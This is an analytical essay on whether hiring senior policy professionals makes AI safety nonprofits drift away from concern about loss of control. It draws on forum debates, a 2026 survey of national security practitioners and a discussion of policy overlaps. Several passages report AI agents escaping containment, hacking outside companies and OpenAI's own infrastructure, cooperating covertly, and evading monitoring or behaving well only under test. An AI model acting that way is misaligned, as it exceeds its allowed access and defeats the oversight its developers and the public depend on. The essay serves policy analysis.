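# Mission Drift When AI Safety Organizations Hire Senior Professionals

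## What is the worry about senior recruits, and who holds it?

AI safety organizations are nonprofits that try to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Suppose one of them, whose founders fear that people will lose control of such systems, has two finalists for director of policy. One is a former defense official with twenty years in government, who knows the relevant congressional committee staff and regards China's progress in AI as the pressing danger. The other is thirty, has spent three years on AI policy and none in government, and shares the founders' fear. The former official could get policymakers to listen to the organization within weeks. The younger candidate might need years to do that, but would then press the founders' case.

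The former official would be a senior recruit, meaning someone an organization hires mainly for experience, standing and contacts gained outside AI safety, and gives authority over its direction. Some people in the field worry that senior recruits bring their old priorities with them. They fear that if an organization hires enough senior recruits, or gives one a high enough position, its focus will drift toward rivalry with China or toward the kinds of damage that officials and lawyers already know how to handle. The founders' original concern would fade without anyone having decided to drop it.

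### The four priorities

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. A policy director working on it might draft a rule requiring developers to test, before release, whether a model evades monitoring or shutdown. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons. A director working on misuse might draft a requirement that sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers' orders. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance or job loss. A bill that makes employers audit their résumé-sorting software would address these harms. Competitiveness is the aim of keeping one's country or its companies ahead in AI, and export controls on advanced chips are a common way to pursue it.

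One measure can serve several of these aims. Someone who fears loss of control may also support chip controls, to reduce the number of developers racing at the frontier. A policy paper's topic is therefore weak evidence of its author's priorities. The reasons given for a measure, and what its backers would give up to get it, are better evidence.

### Why experience is in demand

Short timelines explain much of the former official's appeal. An organization that expects powerful AI in twenty years can hire the thirty-year-old and wait for them to build contacts and a reputation. If it expects powerful AI in three years, it needs someone who already has both, because the laws and government offices that will matter are taking shape now. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* quotes 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, as saying that a lack of senior managers,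 strategists and operational leaders holds back the growth of AI safety organizations more than a lack of money does. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on 17 June 2026, of which 46% had an explicitly senior title and 6% were open to people early in their careers. The senior titles include research and engineering posts, so the count shows demand for experience in general, not for former officials in particular.

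### The argument over experience and shared values

Most of the people who have argued about this in public belong to the effective altruism movement or write for its readers. The movement uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good, and steers money and careers toward them. Reducing risk from AI is one of its main causes, along with global health and animal welfare. The debate has run for years on the movement's online forum, where a hire's agreement with the aims of the organization or the movement is usually called "value alignment". The posts offer opinions, some from people who have run organizations, and hardly any data. The writers were usually thinking of accountants, event managers, researchers and operations staff rather than defense officials, so applying their points to a policy director takes some care.

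The most insistent case for caution is in *Chris Leong's Quick takes* (Leong, 2019), a page of short posts that Leong has kept adding to. He wrote the relevant entry on 18 April 2025, just after three people from Epoch AI, a research group that studies and forecasts AI progress, founded a startup to supply training data that would help AI replace human workers. According to a commenter called harfe, Epoch had received about $9 million from Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Leong thought it short-sighted to consider only how well people do the job. A job also gives people knowledge, reputation and connections they can take elsewhere, so he thought an employer should ask whether it wants to empower that person. He allowed that someone diligent, honest, wise and responsible might deserve that power even with very different views. Leong agreed with another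 commenter, Jason, who replied the same day that "value alignment" was too loose a term for the danger, and that a strong attraction to money or a lack of self-awareness might matter more than anyone's philosophy.

The Epoch episode is weak evidence of drift. The three were not senior recruits, they left, and nobody in the exchange showed that they had changed what Epoch worked on. Matthew Barnett, who had gone from Epoch to the startup, defended it in May 2025, arguing that faster AI progress would bring large medical and economic benefits to people now alive, without predictable long-term harms big enough to outweigh them. That is an open disagreement about AI, which an interviewer could have discovered by asking. In a later thread, collected in *All of Chris Leong's Comments + Replies*, the complaint had become that the AI safety community was too ready to trust Epoch. Ben West asked what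 Epoch had done wrong, and Leong answered that trust can be a mistake even when nobody has misbehaved.

The claim that small departures accumulate appears in a comment on a post published on 15 May 2024. The post, *Hiring non-EA Talent* (Nesic Skuratova, 2024), argued that asking every hire to know the movement's ideas shrinks a pool that is already too small. It described two part-time employees in Serbia, both with charity experience and neither from the movement, who had greatly improved a local group's outreach. The commenter objected that the post had left out the main drawback, which is that people who do not share an organization's values pull it slightly toward mainstream opinion, and the effect shows only over a long period. The commenter added that staff change roles, so a manager who hires someone for a job where values hardly matter may later have to refuse that person a promotion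 to a job where they do. The commenter exempted accountants, who tend to stay in accounting, but named no organization that had drifted in this way.

After a crisis, Zachary Robinson concluded nearly the opposite, that organizations in the movement often underrate experience relative to intelligence and value alignment, above all in fields such as law and finance. In January 2023, shortly after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, Robinson took over the American arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's projects and had received donations from FTX's foundation. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) recounts, among other failures, that some projects had spent money the foundation had promised but not yet paid.

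Robinson did not extend this to every post. Researchers at Open Philanthropy who chose between causes had to share its values, because those values decided the answer. Accountants did not need to, since standard accounting practice suits almost any charity. Lawyers fell in between, and Robinson advised keeping a lawyer on staff who understands the mission and can translate between it and outside specialists. Without such a person, an organization that hires a law firm in an emergency may defer to the firm more than it would endorse on reflection. Here Robinson, who favors hiring more experienced people, is describing a small instance of what Leong fears.

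The closest thing to data in this debate is a spreadsheet made by a commenter under Robinson's post who had also wanted Effective Ventures to bring in more outside experts. To support the case, the commenter listed every major problem the charity had run into and whether experts from outside the movement had helped, but found that outsiders had done better in some cases and insiders in about as many. A second person reported mixed results from a similar exercise. Neither list is public, and another commenter pointed out that if the experts arrived only after insiders had created the problem, their record is weak evidence of what they would have achieved had they been there from the start.

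A blunter argument for experience came from an applicant whom the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organizations, had turned down. The applicant wrote that political campaigns staffed by "true believers" fail far more often than those staffed by veterans, and that politicians who keep winning hire for experience rather than agreement. The applicant gave no figures, and the hiring manager disputed their account of the rejection. Even if the claim is true, campaigns differ from policy nonprofits because a candidate learns on election day whether the veterans succeeded. A nonprofit that works to prevent a catastrophe has no comparable test, so its director can hold many meetings and help pass bills while the original problem gets no attention.

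Some of the disagreement goes away if we separate an organization's mission from membership of the movement, as another commenter under Nesic Skuratova's post urged. People can believe in one organization's mission for their own reasons and have no interest in the rest of the movement. A retired general who fears weapons that nobody can call back may care about loss of control as much as any founder, without having heard of effective altruism. Membership may also be becoming less informative. According to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, some people already regard the movement as a legacy that will fade as the AI safety movement rises.

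Employers can easily mistake a lack of knowledge of the field for a lack of commitment. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, wrote on 13 February 2026 in a reply to *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the context that roles require. Participants quoted in the discussion of *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles in weeks, but a commenter doubted this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring. Teaching can close this gap, but it is less clear that it can resolve a difference in priorities.

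The two camps disagree less about this hire than their slogans suggest. *Organizational alignment* ties the need for shared aims to how hard a job's goals are to measure and how much decision-making power the job carries. The same reasoning appears among animal advocates. *Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement* reports a proposal that organizations hesitate before assigning committed people to work that is easy to monitor and that others could do. A policy director has wide discretion and goals that are very hard to measure, and so resembles Robinson's cause researchers much more than the accountants. Someone who accepts everything Robinson wrote could still insist that the former defense official share the founders' priorities.

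People still disagree about how far an organization should accommodate such a hire. On 16 August 2025, Agarwalla (2019), in *Vaidehi Agarwalla's Quick takes*, another running page, criticized founders who recruit experienced operators but won't share control with them or make the compromises that would let the organization succeed. Leong replied three days later, "I'd typically prefer an organisation to fail than compromise its mission." Agarwalla answered that success had meant success at the stated mission, as the leaders themselves judged it. On that reading the two hardly disagree, but founders may have no independent way to tell whether a senior hire's advice serves the mission. A former official who advises dropping the phrase "loss of control" from a briefing, for example, will say that it does. Economists study this difficulty as the principal-agent problem, which arises when one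 party delegates a task to another that has some freedom in how to carry it out.

### Drift and reasoned change

The recruit may also be right. In *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists*, CarlaZoeC argues that people trying to do good under great uncertainty will make mistakes, and that strong agreement among colleagues weakens the feedback that would reveal those mistakes. An organization that treated every change of emphasis as corruption would lose one of the main benefits of hiring from outside.

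Mission drift should be defined narrowly, as a lasting change in an organization's goals that its founders or funders did not choose and would reject. A deliberate, reasoned change of strategy is not drift. For example, suppose a nonprofit moves half its staff from work on loss of control to work on biological misuse. If its board studied new evidence about what models can do, wrote down its reasons and told donors before asking them for more money, the nonprofit has changed its strategy, perhaps unwisely. If the staff moved because the new director's contacts all worked on biosecurity and the nonprofit's invitations came from them, it has drifted, provided that the founders or funders would have refused the change if asked. Some cases are harder to classify, because a persuasive recruit can change the founders' minds, and founders and funders can disagree about whether a change is drift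 or progress.

Outsiders rarely learn what a board would have refused. They can observe four things, preferably both before and some time after a senior appointment.

- **Stated mission.** Websites, tax filings and job advertisements show what an organization professes to work for. Words are cheap to keep and cheap to change: a nonprofit may retain its founding language long after the work has moved, or soften it for a wary audience while the work stays the same.
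- **Allocation of staff and money.** This is harder to fake. It matters whether a new team on misuse came on top of the work on loss of control or replaced it, since growth can shrink a program's share of the budget without costing it a single researcher.
- **Published output.** Reports, testimony and comments on draft rules allow a count by topic over several years. The count misses private advice, which may be most of what a well-connected recruit provides.
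- **The position taken when priorities conflict.** A proposal to slow the training of the most capable American models, for instance, might lower the risk of losing control and also narrow the country's lead over China. An organization that has to support or oppose it cannot serve both aims. Such moments are rare, and silence at one of them is hard to read, but they reveal more about an organization's order of priorities than a year of publications on subjects where the aims agree.

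## Do experienced policy professionals give loss of control less weight?

The fear about the former defense official assumes a priority gap, which is the difference between the weight a recruit gives to loss of control and the weight the founders or funders give it. Measuring this gap would require asking both groups the same questions, which nobody appears to have done. The best substitute is a 2026 survey of national security practitioners. They named misuse as a leading threat far more often than anything resembling loss of control, but they also thought it fairly likely that AI will escape human control within ten years.

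### How national security practitioners rank the risks

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 17% for Congress. A safety nonprofit hiring a senior professional would look among people like these.

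When respondents ranked the three greatest threats AI poses to US national security, 72% included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next, at 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" tied at 39%. Of these four, the last is closest to loss of control, but it describes a slow version, in which officials hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Respondents who feared a sudden loss of control might not have thought this option covered their concern.

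Responses to this question seem to justify the worry that experienced policy professionals give loss of control less weight. But the wording also made misuse a more likely answer, because it asked about threats to national security, a field that exists largely to deal with adversaries. A former official might name misuse out of professional habit but answer differently if asked what could go most wrong for humanity.

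Respondents sounded much more worried when they had to estimate the probability of losing control. Their median estimate that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put the probability at 10% or more. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%. Some of that spread may come from the wording. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", while the report describes it only as AI operating outside human control. An agent that operated outside human control on a company's network for a weekend would fit only the report's description.

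The same people were much less pessimistic about the consequences. Twenty-six percent gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Most gave a lower figure, commonly between 1% and 5%. A majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within fifty years below 1%. Although different people may account for the results on different questions, together the results suggest that many respondents think people may well lose control of AI and will probably survive it without mass deaths.

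If experienced policy professionals do give loss of control less weight, this could be hard to spot in an interview. Founders who built an organization around loss of control usually did so because they think it could be fatal and permanent. A recruit could agree with them about how likely it is but disagree about how bad it would be, and still truthfully say that it worries them. The disagreement would show only later, when the recruit had to choose between work on loss of control and work on a danger that seemed deadlier.

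The respondents also did not fit the stereotype of the China hawk well. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% favored safety and 29% favored speed. Only 2% strongly favored speed, while 12% strongly favored safety. Sixty-one percent supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Among the risks of military AI, an adversary's AI eroding American technological superiority came third, behind decisions that move too fast for human commanders and weapons that kill without human authorization. In written comments, some respondents stressed winning the competition, while others would have moved resources to arms control even if that somewhat reduced capability.

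People in this profession have long thought about accidents. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, wrote about loss of control in his 2018 essay "Technology Roulette", and the 42 respondents who answered the survey's questions on nuclear weapons feared accidental use more than a deliberate strike. Founders may therefore find that a former nuclear planner readily accepts that complex systems fail in unintended ways but is harder to persuade that an AI system could pursue aims of its own. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list the neglect of loss of control among the points of agreement in the written comments, but their fuller account attributes the hardest questions about it to "a smaller but insistent group". A vocal minority rejected talk of human-level or superhuman AI as unhelpful for policy.

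### How far the survey can be trusted

The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked respondents to suggest others, so the respondents were not a random sample of the profession. Of those who responded, 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favored options near the top of each list. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to sound responsible.

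The sponsors' interests may also have affected who took part. The institute publishes research on warning signs of lost control, and the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* include mandatory off-switches and a ban on developing uncontrollable AI. People who share these concerns were probably more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes for a $150 honorarium. In the foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired Air Force general write that the sample size was meant to prevent too much bias in either direction, but a larger sample drawn from the same contacts would have the same bias.

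The survey therefore probably overstates how much the whole profession worries about loss of control. This bias matters less for studying hiring than it would for studying opinion within the Pentagon. People who already work on AI policy are more likely than the average military officer to join a safety nonprofit, so the sample may resemble the pool of possible recruits better than a random sample of the profession would.

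Some of the survey's publicity made the findings sound stronger than they were. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in its press release that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability, not the share of respondents. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch audience that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, which a median of one in three does not support. The most repeated result, that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept, is based on the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions. That result also covers any catastrophe AI might cause, including one that begins with misuse.

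### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change minds?

The survey closed just before its respondents had a new reason to reconsider. In July and August 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had left the environments meant to contain them. LawAI, a legal research organization, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among those that announced serious failures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation*, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and hacked into outside companies. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called one of these attacks a warning shot.

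Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results. She may be right, but nobody appears to have asked the same people the questions again. The incidents did draw a burst of attention. A House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, and LawAI held a discussion with a Washington think tank where a congressman gave the keynote. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* argued for a kill switch. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, used the escapes to argue for independent oversight. All this could have happened without any skeptics changing their minds, because people who were already worried had the most reason to speak up.

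The incidents can also be read in more than one way. An AI agent that breaks into a company has escaped control, but it has also carried out a cyberattack, and a cybersecurity official can treat it as the kind of problem they have always handled. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come close to doing this when, after describing the incidents, they ask what will happen once "an actual adversary", rather than a confused model, directs such capabilities. The question is reasonable, but it turns an example of lost control into a warning about misuse. A recruit could likewise take the incidents very seriously without changing their priorities.

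Repeating the survey could distinguish between these possibilities if respondents both ranked the risks again and estimated their probabilities. If they considered loss of control more likely than before but still ranked misuse higher, the incidents would have alarmed the profession without closing the gap that founders worry about.

### Congress and the law

The evidence on other professions is much thinner. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the House and Senate staffers polled preferred a combination of federal and state AI rules. That finding concerns who should regulate AI and doesn't show how much weight staffers give loss of control, because someone who wants state rules may want them for chatbots, deepfakes or runaway agents. Congressional aides are also 27 on average, so most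 of them would not count as senior recruits. No comparable survey of lawyers seems to exist, although lawyers are among the people safety nonprofits most want to hire.

Public statements by members of Congress give a rough idea of the political setting in which former aides worked. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* collects such statements in a database and finds that views now largely follow party lines, with Democrats mostly wanting more safeguards and Republicans mostly wanting fewer rules. Two committee lawyers with otherwise identical careers may therefore hold very different views on AI because they worked for different parties, and an average for "former congressional staff" would hide this difference.

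Talk of a race with China is an even poorer guide. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes legislators of both parties invoking the race to support very different policies. A former aide who wrote a dozen speeches about beating China may have used the argument most likely to win votes for a bill they wanted for other reasons.

Lawmakers' worries about AI vary. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 roundtable where one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about pornographic images of real people, and a third about AI systems that might refuse, on moral grounds, to let American forces take lethal action. The third concern is a kind of concern about control, but a safety researcher might want a system that declines some orders. A recruit from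 Congress may use "control" to mean obedience to the chain of command, and founders would be wrong to assume the word refers to their own concern.

### Safety specialists disagree too

A priority gap also depends on what the founders and funders believe, and people in their field disagree widely. Prominent AI researchers put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, anywhere from nearly zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some professional forecasters held that AI is now so entangled with everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others considered the main dangers unrelated to AI substantial in their own right.

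*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers that 59 leaders and thinkers gave at a summit on existential risk in February 2026 and allowed the organizers to publish. In the discussion of the survey, one commenter objected that the group was heavily selected for certain shared beliefs. Another said that widely read memos had urged attendees to prioritize "AI-enabled human takeovers", in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power. In reply, someone conceded that some talks and popular memos had stressed this risk but doubted that they had swayed attendees as much as the commenter implied.

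A takeover of that kind is misuse, since people direct it. A former intelligence officer whose main fear is that a government will use AI to entrench itself would have found others at the summit who shared that fear, but might still alarm a founder who cares only about systems that escape everyone's control. Whether a recruit's priorities differ depends on the organization hiring them, and a board that has never ranked its own priorities cannot tell whether a candidate shares them.

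### Who applies, and who gets picked

The average view in a profession is a poor guide to the views of the members who apply for a particular job. In a hypothetical profession of 1,000 people, 200 (20%) rank loss of control first. If 6% of those 200 apply to a safety organization, and 1% of the other 800 do, then 12 of the 20 applicants (60%) rank loss of control first. That share would fall to a third if people who rank loss of control first were only twice as likely to apply as their colleagues, rather than six times as likely.

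Applicants can also read an organization's website to learn which risks it worries about, then convincingly claim to share that worry. If all eight applicants who don't rank loss of control first do this, the interviews screen out nobody. An employer who then chooses by prestige may do worse than one who chooses at random. To continue the invented example, suppose that four of those eight have held high office, but only three of the twelve who do rank loss of control first, because the twelve spent years on a subject that did little for their careers. A shortlist of former high officials would contain three people who rank loss of control first and four who do not.

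Interviews published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 give some idea of who applies. The interviewers spoke with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and with 7 leaders and recruiters from organizations in the field. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as government, law, technology and communications. The motives they gave included concern about existential and catastrophic risk and a wish to use their experience. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the change.

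Turning down easier or better-paid work is better evidence of conviction than anything a candidate says in an interview, but it does not show which catastrophe the candidate worries about. A senior professional commenting on a related forum post wrote that moving into corporate AI governance would be easier and probably better paid, but seemed less useful. That person could be worried about rogue AI, engineered pandemics or both, and the interviewers published no ranking that would distinguish these motives.

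The interviews also suggest that employers often test for the wrong thing. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice measured familiarity with the community, such as which events candidates had attended, which programs they had completed and whether they knew the vocabulary. Nine candidates said they did not know which signals counted. One had systematically tried different descriptions of their career, depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about alignment or competence.

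This kind of screen can reject a retired general who shares the organization's mission but isn't part of the AI safety movement, and it can admit a well-coached candidate who regards the subject as a branch of cybersecurity. Stereotypes may add to the errors. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, reported hearing from several people that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. That judgment is about working habits, so it isn't evidence of which risks a former official would put first.

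The interviewees were a small group, and most came forward after the interviewers' first article on the subject, so people with frustrating job searches may be overrepresented. Many wanted posts in operations, communications or project management. An organization that wants a well-known former official to run its policy work may never advertise the post and instead call the person it has in mind. That person has not sought out work on loss of control, so the sixfold difference in the invented example would not apply. Some people who are indifferent to the issue will decline the offer, but a good title and salary may be reason enough for others to accept. The profession's average may therefore be a better first guess for the hire that founders worry about most than for people who apply on their own.

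## Would a shift toward misuse, present harms or competition be a loss?

If the organization hires the former defense official and its work shifts, how much the founders lose depends on the direction of the shift. Many policies against misuse also make it harder for AI systems to escape control. Policies against present harms mostly leave that danger unchanged. Policies for competitiveness can reduce it or make it worse, and the founders would lose more if the organization made it worse than if it only worked on something else.

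| Policy tool | Usual reason for it | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Misuse | Reduces it if testers also examine what a model does on its own initiative |
| Security of model weights | Misuse, competitiveness | Reduces it somewhat |
| Incident reporting | Misuse, present harms | Reduces it if developers must report escapes by unreleased models |
| Liability | Present harms | Changes little unless the duty applies before any harm occurs |
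| Chip export controls | Competitiveness | Uncertain: fewer developers at the frontier, but perhaps a faster race |
| Faster military adoption | Competitiveness | Probably worsens it unless strict testing comes first |

### Misuse

Testing before release can serve both aims. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a single federal evaluation, run by the Department of Energy, to look for both systems "going rogue" and systems that hostile actors could exploit. Developers could not deploy high-risk models without complying, according to CircleID's *US Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems*. A policy director who worried only about terrorists could back this bill and still advance much of what the founders wanted.

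The overlap depends on what the evaluators look for. They can test whether a model helps with biological weapons by asking it for instructions and having a biologist grade the answers. It is harder to test whether a model would evade monitoring given the chance, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only while the test lasts. A director focused on misuse might help create a program that tests well for misuse but never funds the research needed to test for evasion.

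Testing before release can also come too late, because models can cause harm during the test itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability to assess the risk of misuse, and had reduced their safeguards to measure the full danger. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

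People who worry about terrorists can reasonably concentrate on the day when terrorists could first use a model, but loss of control requires attention earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had "Safety" in its name until 2025, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks now emerge during development itself. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, likewise treats controls on training, internal use and containment as a separate gap from safety evidence before release. A director who gave up controls on internal use to get a strong release test would therefore help prevent misuse but serve the founders' aims poorly.

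Securing model weights has a more modest effect. Anyone who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Nearly all the state and international rules examined in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* require developers to take security measures such as protecting weights. Security also appeals to people who care mainly about foreign rivals. A bill described in *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, would have the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting American AI from adversaries. Good security helps with loss of control by keeping dangerous models in fewer hands, and limits on outgoing data that hinder thieves could also stop a model from sending out a copy of itself. These measures would do little about a model that misbehaves on its developer's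 own machines, using permissions the developer gave it.

Incident reporting needs only a small extension to cover both dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already puts cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control in one system of risk tiers, and it has a common procedure for critical safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier proposal, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The founders care most about whether such a duty applies to models that no customer has used. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

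The founders would therefore lose less from a shift toward misuse than the change of topic suggests. They would mainly lose work that has no counterpart in misuse research, such as studying why models evade oversight when nobody has asked them to.

### Present harms

Critics of the founders think that a shift toward present harms would correct a mistake. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, makes one of the fuller versions of this case in Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp accept that AI carries long-term risks, but they object to treating superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains, as a future that policy must plan around. They argue that whether anyone builds it is a political choice, and that people who assume it is coming have already given up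 that choice.

Their second objection is to the arithmetic. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are experts' personal judgments, and there is no record of past cases to check them against. Multiplying even a 1% chance by almost endless future generations gives a result that outweighs anything that could happen to people now. This kind of calculation also cannot account for the idea that some rights cannot be traded for other benefits, so that a company may not discriminate against one applicant however much good it does elsewhere.

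Müller and Spielkamp add that work on present harms may also prevent catastrophes. Violations of human rights can erode democracy, and a society with weak democratic institutions may fail to coordinate when a graver threat appears. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as one that starts with misaligned AI, and think it gets less attention because it is harder to model. They concede that showing how common this bias toward easily modeled risks is would take empirical research.

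They also suspect that the focus on extinction suits AI companies, whose profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can therefore appear responsible by funding research on superintelligence while avoiding accountability for harm it does today. On this view, a lawyer who shifts a safety nonprofit's work from superintelligence to discriminatory hiring software is helping real people whom the founders overlooked.

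The claim that attention to superintelligence draws resources away from documented harms is harder to establish. Müller and Spielkamp cite a 2023 estimate that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety. That money displaced work on present harms only if the funder would otherwise have paid for such work, and a funder with roots in effective altruism might have spent it on global health or animal welfare instead. Legislators' time is a better example, because both sides must share it. In a briefing written before the escapes of summer 2026, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems with frontier risks it called speculative and remote, though potentially catastrophic, and asked how legislators should weigh them.

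People who put loss of control first can answer the point about future generations by counting only people alive today. With a world population of about eight billion, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance to eight million. These probabilities are guesses, but ignoring the risk means guessing that the probability is close to zero.

People who think the shift would be a loss also argue that few people work on loss of control. Victims of discrimination can go to court, and there are laws, agencies and experienced lawyers to help them, although often not enough. Loss of control has hardly any such institutions, so one additional capable person may make a larger difference there. How much larger depends on who counts as working on loss of control, and it is unclear whether a safety researcher who mostly makes chatbots more polite does.

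The last part of the reply is that legislators can ban a discriminatory practice after it has hurt people and still protect everyone who comes later, but protection against an irreversible loss of control over AI has to be in place before it happens. Müller and Spielkamp themselves quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write that "some solutions need to be started well in advance".

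This reply makes a better case that the danger is large than that anyone can reduce it. Enormous stakes do not justify work that has no effect, and a nonprofit that prevents a few thousand wrongful rejections a year can at least show its results. The incidents of summer 2026 make it harder to call the danger "speculative", but they do not show that extinction is likely or force anyone to adopt the founders' view. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), written on behalf of a digital rights group, responds to AI break-ins by pointing to long-standing security practices that the companies could have followed.

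Policies against present harms often don't reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and liability is one example. A lawsuit works well when there is a victim, a provable loss and a defendant who can pay. A catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit afterward adds little to a developer's caution. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. This would help most with harms that are frequent and easy to prove.

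Duties that apply before harm occurs can do more. In September 2026, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes an approach modeled on terrorism insurance, where the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical attacks. Doing the same for severe AI risks would produce cost estimates while there was still time to use them.

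A recruit with a background in consumer protection could also bring allies. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen signed the September letter to the Senate alongside the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm. The signatories asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, citing models that had escaped human oversight. Müller and Spielkamp consider the two perspectives "structurally at odds" as long as one side's method gives extinction overwhelming weight. The letter suggests that the two sides can agree on a law without settling that philosophical dispute.

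### Competitiveness

People who want their country to stay ahead argue that a lead gives developers time to work on safety. A developer can stop to fix a model that evades monitoring and still release first if it is a year ahead of its nearest rival, but will be tempted to continue without fixing it if the lead is only a week. They also doubt that an authoritarian government would take as much care if it reached the same capabilities first. If they are right, a former defense official who works to keep China behind is also working to prevent loss of control.

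Their opponents reply that a lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down. The usual reason for not slowing down today, that the rival will catch up, will sound just as good next month. Efforts to extend the lead may also frighten the rival into cutting its own testing, leaving both sides with less time than before.

The size of the American lead limits how much safety work it leaves time for. China was roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier, according to *After Mythos*, national security advice from the think tank IAPS. That would allow a thorough round of testing and perhaps some repairs. If making very capable systems safe takes years of research, a developer that used the whole lead for safety work would still not have finished.

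Some leading AI companies now want to coordinate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for "pacing the frontier", with independent evaluators inside AI companies and safety standards coordinated across developers and governments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. OpenAI has proposed combining collective action among developers with government incentives and international collaboration. This suggests that the leading companies do not think they can slow down alone, although companies can also gain from rules that hold back their competitors.

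Both sides could therefore accept a lead that came with a plan for using it. A recruit who wants a lead for the sake of safety should be able to say what would justify giving some of it up. The answer could affect the recruit's advice on legislation. *The FRONTIER Act*, in the bill text from Representative Trahan's office, defines mitigation as acceptable when it is enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so anyone who counts an advantage over China as a large benefit will find more risk acceptable.

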